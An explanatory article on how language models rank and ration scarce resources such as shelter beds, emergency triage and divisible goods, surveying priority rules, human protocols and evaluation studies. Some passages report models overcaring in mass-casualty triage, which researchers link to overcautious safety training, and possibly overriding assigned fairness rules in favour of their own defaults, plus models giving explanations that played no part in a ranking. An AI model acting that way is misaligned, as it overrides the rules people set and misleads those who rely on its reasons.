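# How language models ration scarce resources among competing requesters

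## What it means for a language model to ration

Rationing is handing out a scarce good by some means other than price. A good is scarce when people ask for more of it than is available when they need it. Examples include hospital beds, donor organs, subsidised flats, a support agent's attention and time on a shared computer. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles in early 2024, and that the housing system had 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied.

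Committees, nurses and caseworkers have long decided who gets scarce resources first, sometimes using points systems. Researchers are now testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in that role. The models take in a written description of each case and produce text in reply.

A requester is a person, household, customer or program that asks for a share of something scarce. A priority rule, such as first come, first served, is a stated procedure that uses facts about requesters to put them in order. A protocol is a priority rule that an institution has written down, with its categories and steps, and adopted. A model given no rule will still produce an order if asked, and that order reflects the model's default priorities.

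### The families of priority rule

The standard list of allocation principles comes from medicine. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted eight principles into four families by the value behind each: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

Lotteries and first come, first served belong to the equal-treatment family. A lottery requires almost no information and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores all differences between requesters. A patient who stands to gain 40 years of life would get the same odds as one who stands to gain four months. Persad and colleagues consider first come, first served worse than a lottery because well-off people hear of openings sooner, travel faster and can wait in line without losing a job or leaving a child alone.

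Giving priority to the greatest need, which in medicine means treating the sickest first, favours whoever would fare worst without help. Giving priority to the youngest reflects the same concern for the worst-off but measures it over a whole life, so the person who has lived the fewest years counts as the worst-off.

Rules of greatest benefit are based on what the resource will achieve, and they can conflict with each other. Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would each live another ten. Saving the most lives means choosing the three, but saving the most life-years means choosing the 20-year-old, since the three would live only 30 more years in total.

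Priority for social usefulness can be based on future or past contributions. Workers who make a vaccine may get priority because their recovery helps everyone else. Giving priority to past organ donors rewards what they have already done, and many people call that desert. Both approaches invite abuse and intrusive questions. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle weighed "social worth" when they allocated dialysis machines, and critics objected that they favored parents and churchgoers.

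Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it ignores a relevant consideration and flawed if it relies on an irrelevant one. Of the eight principles they assess, they find none sufficient alone and reject two outright: first come, first served, and sickest first. Their rejection of sickest first is easier to dispute because it assumes lasting scarcity, where giving a liver to the sickest patient today takes it from someone with a slower disease who will later be just as sick. The objection is much weaker in an emergency department on an ordinary evening, where less ill patients wait some hours and then see a doctor. Persad and colleagues reply that even temporary shortages do not guarantee a second chance.

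A hypothetical example shows how much the rules diverge. Five households want two shelter beds. Each household has a place in the queue, a need score (higher means worse off) and an estimate of how much a bed would reduce its risk of returning to homelessness.

| Household | Arrival | Need score | Cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2nd | 9 | 5 |
| C | 3rd | 12 | 10 |
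| D | 4th | 11 | 35 |
| E | 5th | 6 | 40 |

First come, first served gives the beds to A and B. Highest need first gives them to C and D, and greatest benefit first gives them to D and E. A lottery gives every household a 2 in 5 chance. Total risk falls by 15 points under first come, first served, by 45 under highest need first, by 75 under greatest benefit first, and by an average of 40 under the lottery. Greatest benefit first therefore reduces risk by far the most, but it leaves C, the neediest of the five households, without a bed.

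Many institutions blend rules. The points systems for donor organs in the United States, as Persad and colleagues described them in 2009, combined waiting time, severity and prognosis. Waiting time counted most for kidneys, and severity for hearts. The shelter could likewise score each household as *k* × need + benefit, so that one point of need counts as much as *k* points of risk. D gets a bed whatever the value of *k*. The other bed goes to E if *k* is below 5 and to C if it is above 5, because C scores 12*k* + 10 and E scores 6*k* + 40. The facts about the households don't determine *k*, so somebody has to choose it. A model that ranks the five without instructions has in effect already made some such choice.

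### Why institutions settle on different rules

In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster studied how draft boards, transplant teams, adoption agencies and university admissions offices make these choices. He uses "local justice" to mean the principles and procedures that such bodies develop for allocating their own scarce good. Each body responds to its applicants' needs, outside agencies and its own organisational demands, and the mix differs from place to place. A society can therefore draft soldiers by lot, lay off workers by seniority and admit students on merit without anyone having chosen a general theory of fairness.

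The type of allocation task also matters. The economist Alvin Roth's (1993) review of *Local Justice* set out Elster's three types: selection, which ranks people and serves them from the top until the good runs out; admission, which serves everyone above a threshold; and placement, which matches people to goods that differ from one another. Roth wanted more attention to incentives. He gave the example of doctors who had begun to put unborn fetuses on the waiting list for heart transplants so that the fetuses would build up waiting time before birth, which forced a revision of the rule. A priority rule changes the behaviour of the people it ranks, and some of the oddities in a mature protocol are probably revisions made in response.

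Homeless services in North America now mostly put the most vulnerable people first, but they did not always. OrgCode, a consulting firm that helped to build the field's best-known questionnaire, says it wanted to replace allocation by arrival order, by luck, and "as a reward for good behavior", the last of which is a rule of desert. Since 2012 the US housing department has also required the local bodies it funds to standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first.

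Medical triage, by contrast, often prioritizes patients by expected improvement, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Street-Level AI*, a study of how models rank homeless households. The criterion depends on the situation. Emergency departments usually treat the sickest patients first, but after a disaster, when staff cannot treat everyone in time, they try to save the most lives or life-years.

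### Two working protocols

OrgCode helped to build a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) compares homelessness to a mass casualty event in which staff must decide whom to treat first. An interviewer, who may be a volunteer, spends about ten minutes asking questions with yes, no or one-word answers, and takes the answers as given. For example, a person gets one point for being 60 or older, and another for either two or more years of homelessness or four or more episodes in the past three years.

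*Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the tool with 34 questions, which yield a score from 0 to 16. A score of 8 or higher suggests permanent housing with support services, 4 to 7 suggests temporary help with rent, and 3 or lower suggests support services alone.

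Its faults are well documented. Petry and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues (2018), who found that scores shifted when the same person answered again or had a different interviewer, and Wilkey and colleagues (2019), who found lower scores among people of colour than among White people. Evidence is mixed on whether a high score predicts a return to homelessness. Brown and colleagues found no significant link, but Petry and colleagues found one in records from 16 communities.

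In December 2020 OrgCode announced it would phase out the questionnaire, complaining that communities had let a "decision assistance tool" make their decisions. Los Angeles once used the scores to set people's places in the queue but now uses them as one test of eligibility, a move from selection to admission in Elster's terms.

The Emergency Severity Index sorts patients on arrival into five levels of urgency. More than 70% of US emergency departments use it, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). A triage nurse assigns the level using vital signs and judgement. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and the less urgent levels depend largely on how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need. Nurses in the study put 61.4% of visits on level 3, so the index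 alone cannot determine the order in which to treat most waiting patients.

Sax and colleagues compared the urgency levels nurses assigned at 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals with the care patients then received. Based on that later care, they judged that nurses had mistriaged 32.2% of the visits, mostly by rating patients as too urgent. The index identified only 65.9% of critically ill patients. Black patients accounted for 15.1% of visits but 18.2% of those rated not urgent enough.

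Version 5 of the index appeared in 2023, after the study period. Both records matter for judging models, because the human protocols a model might assist or replace also produce many errors.

### How researchers put a model to the task

The simplest method is to show the model one case at a time and ask for a score or a yes or no. But the model may give many cases the same result. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a related task, the grading of written answers. The 2026 paper *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that the grading model gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers. If requesters were tied in this way, something other than the score would have to decide who received the resource.

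Asking a model to approve or refuse one request at a time can hide its preferences among requesters. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who receives emailed requests for a paywalled article, a non-public dataset or a CV. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small ones, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a pilot, each model saw a single request at a time and approved every one, whatever the requester's country. When the models were then shown two requesters and could help only one, the three large models leaned towards the Global South and the two small ones towards the Global North.

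When requests are made separately, approving one takes nothing from anyone else, so a model can approve them all and show no preference. Under a forced choice, approving one requester means refusing the other. The scarcity here is artificial, since a professor can email the same article to both people, so the result is weak evidence about how these models would handle an actual inbox. It is better evidence that a lack of preference on separate requests does not carry over to a setting with limited places.

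Audits of bias have the same gap. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested ten models on two allocation tasks and found that common measures, based on average differences between groups' scores, did not reliably reveal who would lose out when places were limited. Among the five households, for example, D would lose the bed to B if its need score fell by three points, but the same drop would change nothing for A, which was not going to get a bed on need anyway.

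In pairwise comparison, the model decides which of two requesters should come first. In the 2025 homelessness study, the model read about two households and had to assign one to transitional housing, which is scarce, and the other to an emergency shelter. The fixed answer format did not allow a tie. Pairwise comparison can recover differences that separate scores miss. It did so when the August 2025 version of GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of written answers, and the model nearly always picked a winner even though the prompt allowed a tie.

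A forced choice can produce a winner even when the model has hardly any preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model scored one side significantly higher overall. When asked to choose, the same models still named winners, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single forced choice whether the model has a real preference. Repeating the question helps, and so does swapping which requester comes first, because the order of listing alone can change some models' choices, which is called an order effect.

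Ranking a whole list at once takes fewer queries, but Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Rank?* that the results depend on the length of the list, the order of the cases and the wording of the prompt. The usual alternative is to build the list from pairwise comparisons, for instance by counting wins. Five households make ten pairs. If a model followed the need scores exactly, C would win four comparisons, D three, B two, E one and A none.

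The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for a hundred households. A sorting procedure could rank them with roughly 660 comparisons, but only if the answers are never circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Models' answers are sometimes circular, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out, and sorting is then unreliable.

A model can also allocate the resource directly, one decision at a time. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with a model that assigns tasks, which represent work opportunities, to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. After each assignment, the allocating model receives updated figures for efficiency and inequality. Efficiency is the number of tasks completed successfully divided by their cost. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which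 is 0 when every recipient has had the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient has had them all. The overall score is efficiency × (1 − Gini).

Earlier choices affect later ones here, unlike in a one-off ranking, because a recipient who gets no tasks builds no record of success. Shi and colleagues also grouped the tasks so that the same recipients stayed strongest throughout a run. Sending every task to them raises both efficiency and the Gini coefficient.

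## Four views on who should decide the order

Shi and colleagues decided for themselves how to trade efficiency against equality. A shelter that ranks households by *k* × need + benefit has to choose *k*, the weight on need, and people disagree about who should choose it. On the written-rule view, an accountable body such as a housing board should set the rule, and a model should at most apply it. On the learned-preference view, developers should train a model to reproduce the priorities of the people concerned. On the model-judgement view, a capable model may weigh cases itself when the rules don't settle them. On the human-decision view, a person must make the final choice, whatever a model advises.

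Institutions can combine these views. A hospital could adopt a written protocol, have a model flag doubtful cases and let a nurse make the final decision. The views conflict when the protocol, the public, the model and the nurse would each put a different patient first.

### A written rule

If the shelter's board sets *k* at 3, the beds go to households D and E, and C gets none. C can ask to see the calculation, check whether the interviewer recorded its need score correctly, dispute the forecast for E, or petition the board to raise *k* above 5. Voters who dislike the result can replace the board. Any other household with C's numbers would have got the same result. A language model's explanation is a weaker substitute for the calculation, because a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its ranking.

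This argument applies even if the rule is flawed. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues concede that the scoring systems used for homeless services have known biases and inconsistencies, but add that communities adopted them through a social and political process, so the scores at least reflect a collective decision about who gets public benefits. A chatbot's default priorities did not go through such a process.

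A rule can also exclude certain factors. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) cites Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". Armies had always sorted their wounded, but Larrey's innovation was to ban considering rank, so a bleeding private was treated before a colonel with a broken wrist. Basu accepts that any service with limited capacity must sort, but thinks sorting is legitimate only to the extent that it follows need. He worries that triage software will treat a patient's social identity, or her skill at describing symptoms, as a sign of how ill she is.

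Simple rules also have a practical advantage. In *A Rule Search Framework for the Early Identification*, John and Messier (2022) searched 12 years of records from a shelter in Calgary, Canada, for rules that would identify future long-term residents early. The rules are thresholds on counts of events such as nights slept, counselling sessions and bans from the building. They cut the median time to identify these people from 297 days to 162. John and Messier argue that shelter staff can understand a threshold and check it against experience, whereas even logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights and adds up factors, is opaque to most people. An algorithm found these rules, but staff can read and debate them and run them as a database query. People who favour written rules can therefore use machine learning without letting a model rank anyone.

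The main difficulty is that a rule which treats like cases alike also repeats its mistakes. Critics have found the VI-SPDAT crude and biased, and the Emergency Severity Index has a similar problem. Basu points out that in the 5.3 million visits Sax and colleagues audited, 176,131 patients got a level below what their illness called for. Black patients were at higher risk of this, and so were people who had recently been in intensive care. It happened to the latter group 37% more often, even though their charts recorded the stay. Nurses use judgement when they assign a level, so it is hard to tell how much of this a better-written index would fix.

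Defenders of written rules can reply that people can find and correct bias in a recorded score. Sax and colleagues could count the errors because every visit had a level on file, and Los Angeles has already cut back its use of the VI-SPDAT. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, although correction is slow and people are refused in the meantime. It is a weaker answer to the charge of crudeness, because a ten-minute questionnaire can't capture everything that matters about a family, even if it is amended.

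### The preferences of the people concerned

Supporters of the learned-preference view doubt that there is a correct *k* for a board to find. They argue that if reasonable people weigh need against benefit differently, a model should reflect how the affected population chooses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, trace the idea to the principle that "those who will be impacted should be consulted". Researchers have applied the idea to kidney exchanges, food donations and driverless-car dilemmas.

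The usual method is to ask people to compare cases in pairs and fit a model to their answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, gives each case *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets the probability that people choose *i* over *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The developer can then estimate strengths from facts about each case, including cases that nobody in the survey saw.

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 about who should receive a donated kidney. In one comparison, interviewees chose between a patient with a dependant, who would gain 10 years of life, and a patient with no dependants, who would gain 20. The patients also differed in other ways, such as weight. Twelve interviewees chose the first patient and eight chose the second, so the fitted strengths are 3 to 2.

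Given that split, a model could always choose the first patient, which gives the eight dissenters no influence, or it could run a weighted lottery that chooses the first patient 60% of the time. The lottery preserves the disagreement, but two identical pairs of patients may then get opposite answers. Preventing that is part of the reason for the written-rule view.

A shelter would also have to decide whose choices count, and might ask taxpayers, caseworkers or homeless people. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Krütli and colleagues, who found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured significantly different policies for allocating organs. A survey can also bring in considerations that many people would want to exclude. Some of the 20 interviewees wanted a record of serious crime to count against a patient, while others thought this would add to existing unfairness.

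It is also unclear how much weight survey answers deserve. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview about points such as whether dependants should matter. Two of the pairs they saw came from Boerstler and colleagues (2024), who found that many people reversed their choice when they saw the same pair again at another time. A quick answer about strangers that the respondent might later reverse is a weak basis for refusing someone a kidney.

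Keswani and colleagues suggest better consultation, for example through citizens' assemblies, whose members discuss a subject until they agree on a policy. This deals with snap judgements, but it also brings the view close to its rival, because an assembly that has agreed on a policy can write it down. The remaining difference is the claim that a trained model can apply the assembly's judgement to cases its members never discussed.

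### The judgement of the model

Supporters of the model-judgement view would let a language model use what it reads in a nurse's note or a caseworker's file when deciding the order. These records contain facts that no questionnaire covers, and a model can read them in full at any hour. Conventional machine-learning tools for triage need structured data and make little use of free text, as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* points out, while human triage varies from person to person and gets worse when many patients arrive at once.

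They can also point out that rules have never decided everything. The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as caseworkers and police officers, who deal with people directly and have discretion over how to apply policy to each person. These workers have too little time and information, and their agencies' goals are often ambiguous or at odds with their own. They use shortcuts for most cases and save their effort for the hard ones.

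Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, looked for such discretion in records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, when no formula determined who got which service. They fitted decision trees at most four levels deep to approximate the shortcuts. One branch predicted transitional housing for male heads of household with a monthly income of $666.50 or less if they had called the hotline before or were under 23. The trees correctly predicted 9,481 of 12,546 assignments. The researchers treated the other 3,065, nearly a quarter, as discretionary.

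A more complex algorithm predicted the caseworkers' choices much better, so those departures evidently followed some consistent pattern that short rules missed. Given one household that went to emergency shelter and one that did not, the short tree ranked the two correctly about 76% of the time and the complex algorithm about 95%.

The researchers then examined two groups of households: 688 that caseworkers had moved up, giving them transitional housing when the tree predicted emergency shelter, and 749 that caseworkers had moved down. The researchers estimated each household's vulnerability with an imitation of the VI-SPDAT. They defined benefit as the predicted chance of returning to homelessness after emergency shelter minus the predicted chance after transitional housing. They compared each group's averages with those of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households with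 the same predicted service.

Both groups were less vulnerable than randomly chosen groups would be. The households that caseworkers moved up also stood to gain significantly more from transitional housing than the random groups did, although caseworkers had no access to predictions of benefit. The households they moved down stood to lose about as much as a random group. Pokharel and colleagues read this as evidence that caseworkers avoided extra harm. A less generous reading is that caseworkers were good at choosing whom to move up but no better than chance at choosing whom to move down. The benefits are statistical estimates, because nobody observes how the same household would have fared under both services.

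The study is good evidence that discretion can add something to simple rules, but weaker evidence for giving discretion to a model. The families may have given the caseworkers information that was never recorded in the file. The caseworkers also made a value judgment when they gave scarce places to less vulnerable households with more to gain. Those choices would depart from the federal policy of putting the most vulnerable first.

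Medicine offers better tests of what a model can judge from a file alone. In an early one, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a set of 10,000 pairs of emergency patients with different levels on the Emergency Severity Index. The model had to name the sicker patient using only the history in each doctor's note, without vital signs. It agreed with the recorded levels in 89% of pairs. On a subsample of 500 pairs, it scored 88%, and a resident physician who read the same text scored 86%.

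The 89% somewhat overstates how accurate the model would be in practice. Williams and colleagues used equal numbers of every combination of levels, so their sample had far more easy contrasts than a real waiting room. When they weighted the results by the actual mix of patients, accuracy fell to 83%. For level 2 against level 3, it was 75%. Doctors had also written the notes after triage, when they may have known more than the triage nurse did. The test also left out pairs on the same level, where a second opinion would be most useful. In the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, two patients picked at random would both be on level 3 about 38% of the time.

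A follow-up on children was less encouraging. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) asked the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini to compare 114,052 pairs of visits, using a prompt based on the index's handbook. It picked the sicker child in 73% of pairs, but in only 52% of those where an adolescent was sicker than an infant. Its choices still predicted which child would die within 30 days, or stay longer in intensive care, at least as well as the levels staff assigned. Narang and colleagues argue that levels exist only because clinicians cannot practically rank every patient individually. A model could do so, and could update the order as people waited.

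In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two doctors diagnosed 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital from their records. The model's diagnosis was exactly right or very close in about 67% of cases, against 50–55% for the doctors, according to EBC News (2026). With fuller records, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%. According to the abstract, which MedicalBrief reproduced, the model beat the physicians' baseline in every experiment. Better diagnosis should help with triage, but neither the model nor the doctors were asked to put patients in order.

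These results contrast with those of a test that is closer to the work of a triage nurse, who starts with a complaint and has to ask for the rest. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models progressively longer portions of conversations between nurses and patients and asked for an urgency level at five points in each conversation. They measured agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measure squares the size of each error, so a miss by four levels counts 16 times as much as a miss by one.

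The best model reached 0.295, while three clinicians reached between 0.887 and 0.929 on the same conversations. The models did considerably better on completed records, so tests on those records probably overstate what they could do at the front desk. The models' answers also clustered in the middle of the scale, so they did little to distinguish patients. However, a language model had written 425 of the 475 conversations.

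Completed records do not guarantee good results either. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on up to 39,375 real cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Agreement with the physicians' triage levels, on the same kappa measure, ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 in its Instant mode to 0.467 for DeepSeek v3.1.

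Supporters of model judgement can fairly reply that every model named in these tests dates from 2025 or earlier, and that a model's setup also matters. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system in Hong Kong that looked up triage guidelines and similar past cases before it assigned a level. Its levels seemed better than the nurses' initial ones, judged by what later happened to the patients.

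But this reply concerns competence. Later outcomes can show which patient was sicker, but not whether the choice between households C and E should have been based on need or benefit. Even a model that read files perfectly would still need a value for *k*.

### A person's final say

Supporters of the human-decision view argue first that people can be held responsible for their decisions. A supervisor can ask a caseworker to justify a refusal, and a hospital can discipline a clinician who ignores a dying patient, but neither can hold a model to account in a comparable way. Supporters add that the caseworker or clinician has met the person and may have noticed something missing from the file.

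Many learned-preference systems use a linear model, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but half of the 20 people in the kidney interviews reasoned with thresholds or similar adjustments. In a linear model, if each dependant adds *w* points, a second dependant adds as much as the first. One interviewee thought that having dependants should count but that two should count no more than one, which no single value of *w* can represent. Others cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger to a dialysis patient became serious. Some counted only young children.

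Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One feared a system with no empathy. Another liked the idea of following the computer's answer and not having to feel guilty, which is close to what supporters of the human-decision view want to prevent.

These findings are stronger evidence against linear models than against language models, which can represent thresholds and exceptions. Keswani and colleagues answer that neural networks process information differently from people, so even if a model's choices match ours, we may have little reason to trust how it makes them. The interviews covered 20 lay people with three pairs each, so they show the variety of moral reasoning better than they measure how common any pattern is.

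A more serious problem for this view is that a person who receives advice may not decide independently. Pokharel and colleagues describe interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) with child welfare workers who used a risk-screening algorithm. The workers used their own knowledge of a family to make up for what the algorithm missed, but they sometimes followed it against their best judgement under pressure from their organisation.

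Advice can also change what people value. In an experiment by Kube and colleagues (2022), which Pokharel and colleagues recount, 458 online participants decided which of two households should get transitional housing. Some saw only basic facts about each household, while others also saw a low, medium or high predicted risk of returning to homelessness. Although the software gave only forecasts, they pushed undecided participants towards households with better expected outcomes. They also strengthened the preferences of participants who already favoured either more vulnerable households or those with better expected outcomes. The participants were not caseworkers, who might hold firmer views.

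Human discretion has problems even without an algorithm. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats departures from a needs-first rule as a limited budget, because managers and the shortage of places limit how many can be made. The best strategy is to depart from the rule only when the gain exceeds what the same departure would probably be worth later.

Suppose a worker can depart from the rule once in two days. On half of all days a departure would gain nothing, and on the other half it would gain 20 points on average. Saving the departure for the second day is therefore worth 10 points, so the worker should use it on the first day only for a gain of at least 10, but on the second day for any gain. A household that would gain 8 points thus gets the place on the second day but not on the first, although the worker has made no mistake.

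The St. Louis records show some variation of this sort. The odds that a caseworker departed from the usual pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 41% lower in December than in October. Each transitional place that had opened up in the previous week was associated with about 5% lower odds of moving a household down. Staffing, or a different mix of cases after the weekend, could explain the calendar effects, though the effect on a family asking for help is the same whatever the cause.

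Supporters of human decision can answer that institutions should control how advice reaches people. Wong and Wong propose that their system flag high-risk cases and those where its assessment differs from the nurse's level, and Narang and colleagues would use a model to monitor waiting patients for changes in their condition. A nurse who has already assigned a level has at least formed a view before seeing a flag. But both teams worked from past records, so neither could observe whether nurses would weigh the flags or simply obey them.

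### The facts in dispute

The four views disagree about values, but they also rely on claims that researchers can test. Under the written-rule view, language models are useful only if they apply a stated rule correctly, including to messy files that ordinary software cannot read. Where the rule has gaps, the model falls back on its default priorities, so it matters whom it favours without instructions. These defaults matter most to anyone who wants the model to use its own judgement.

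Stability matters on every view. If a second run or a slight rewording produces a different order, a refused household has a grievance, and a caseworker gets advice that depends on when or how she asked. Larrey's ban on counting rank also raises the question of whether a name, a label or a place in the list moves someone up or down when it should make no difference. On the learned-preference view, training would also have to teach a model a population's priorities from a limited number of choices, and the model would have to apply them to people unlike anyone in the survey.

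## Do models carry out a rule they are given?

To tell whether a model follows a rule, researchers need conflict cases, in which the rule and the model's default priorities favour different requesters. For example, if a shelter tells a model to rank households by need and the model puts household C first, the rule may have made no difference, because a model that favours the neediest by default would have picked C anyway.

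The five households in the shelter example can be used to test whether a model follows a rule. A researcher would first ask the model, without giving it a rule, which household in each of the ten pairs should get a bed, repeating every question and swapping the order of the two names. Suppose the model always picks the needier household. The researcher would then tell it to use first come, first served, and ask again. In four pairs (B and E, C and D, C and E, D and E) the earlier arrival is also the needier, so a model that ignored the new rule would still get 40% of its answers right. It would get the other six wrong, because need and arrival order conflict in those pairs, so the researcher should score the model on the share of those six choices that match the rule. As a further check, the researcher can change the rule to last come, first served, which should reverse all ten answers.

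A model can fail a conflict case for different reasons. When *k*, the weight on need, is 3, C scores 46 points and E scores 58, so E should get the second bed. If the model gives it to C instead, it may have misread E's 40-point cut in risk as 4 points. It may have read both files correctly but miscalculated the scores. Or it may have calculated both scores correctly but overridden the rule because C is the neediest household. Asking the model to write down the facts, the scores and the choice as separate steps helps distinguish these causes, although the written steps may not be the ones that led to its choice.

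### Sorting casualties by protocol

Disaster medicine has protocols with set answers, so it is a natural place to test models. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) uses 87 patient descriptions from the training materials for START, a protocol for mass-casualty incidents, and JumpSTART, its version for children. The model played a doctor at a stadium bombing and had to put each patient in one of four categories. "Minor" patients can look after themselves for now, "delayed" patients can wait several hours, and "immediate" patients need care within the hour to survive. "Expectant" patients will probably die even with treatment, and get only palliative care.

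The six models, all now outdated, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and two open models from Mistral. All except the smallest, Mistral-7B, consistently beat random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time.

Kirch and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into overcaring, which gives a patient too many resources, undercaring, which gives too few, and failures to answer in the required format. The GPT and Claude models mostly overcared, while the two Mistral models mostly undercared. The researchers suspect that safety training made the commercial models overcautious, and they consider undercaring the more serious mistake because it neglects someone in need. In a disaster, the two mistakes differ less than they seem to, because treating a patient who cannot be saved leaves another patient without care.

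Reminding models of ethics usually made no difference or made their answers worse, although Kirch and colleagues had expected it to help. One prompt told the model to follow moral duties, and another told it to maximise overall well-being. The well-being prompt cut GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by about 60%, even though the purpose of triage is to save as many people as possible. The broad principle in the prompt may conflict with the narrower definitions of the triage categories. A prompt that cast the model as an assistant to a profit-driven medical company cut GPT-4's odds by about 86%. The models did best with the neutral wording of the original training questions, and the researchers recommend sticking to factual prompts.

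The models never saw the full protocol, so it is hard to say how many of their errors were failures to follow it. The prompts described START's four categories but left out its fixed series of checks, which begins with whether the patient can walk. In one published example, GPT-3.5 classed a 13-year-old girl with an object lodged in her buttock as minor, when the correct category was delayed. The model had correctly noted that she could not walk, but it had not been told that walking determines whether a patient is classed as minor. The researchers also did not ask the models to rank patients without any categories, so the overcaring could reflect either a default priority that overrode the protocol or poor medical judgement.

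### Following a named idea of fairness

Researchers who study fair division can avoid medical judgement by giving the model every relevant number. Suppose Ann values three items that cannot be split at 4, 3 and 3, and Ben values them at 6, 5 and 1. Giving each item to whoever values it most produces the largest total, so Ann gets the third item, worth 3 to her, and Ben gets the other two, worth 11 to him.

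Fairness can mean several things. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. It is equitable if people value their own shares equally, or as nearly equally as possible. It satisfies maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, if it makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The division with the largest total fails all of these tests. It gives Ann a share she values at 3, while she values Ben's at 7. If Ann gets the second and third items and Ben gets the first, each values their own share at 6. Ann values Ben's share at 4, and Ben values hers at 6, so neither envies the other.

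This second division is envy-free, equitable and maximin, so a model that proposed it could be following any of the definitions. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) built a case in which the definitions lead to different divisions. One person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. The researchers gave four models from 2024 one goal at a time, explained in plain words, and asked each question 100 times. The table shows how often the models met the goal.

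| Assigned goal | Example of a division that meets it (value to each person) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 and 40 | 88% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Maximin | 45 and 65 | 71% | 87% | 40% | 31% |
| Envy-freeness | 45 and 40 | 52% | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Equal values | 35 and 35 | 16% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

This comes close to a conflict-case test, because Hosseini and Khanna also measured the models' defaults. When the prompt asked only for "an allocation", or for the most desirable one, every model most often chose the allocation with the largest total in this case. So the models did very well when the assigned goal matched their default and much worse when it did not. Telling a model that it "cares" about a kind of fairness, rather than assigning it as a goal, made little difference.

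This pattern could arise because the models overrode their instructions or because they miscalculated. A model can find the largest total by giving each item to whoever values it most, but it has to compare whole allocations to find the equal division. There are 27 allocations here, since each item can go to either person or to nobody. The models' explanations suggest that they miscalculated. They often handed out items one by one to people who valued them highly, and they compared numbers incorrectly or misused the definitions of fairness.

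In another case, the models usually failed to apply the rule they were given. Three people each get one item, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and five units of money are left over. Giving all the money to the second person makes the three values equal. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to equalise everyone's value, GPT-4o found this answer 37% of the time and the other models 7% or less. In a questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), 55% of people proposed it when asked only for a fair division.

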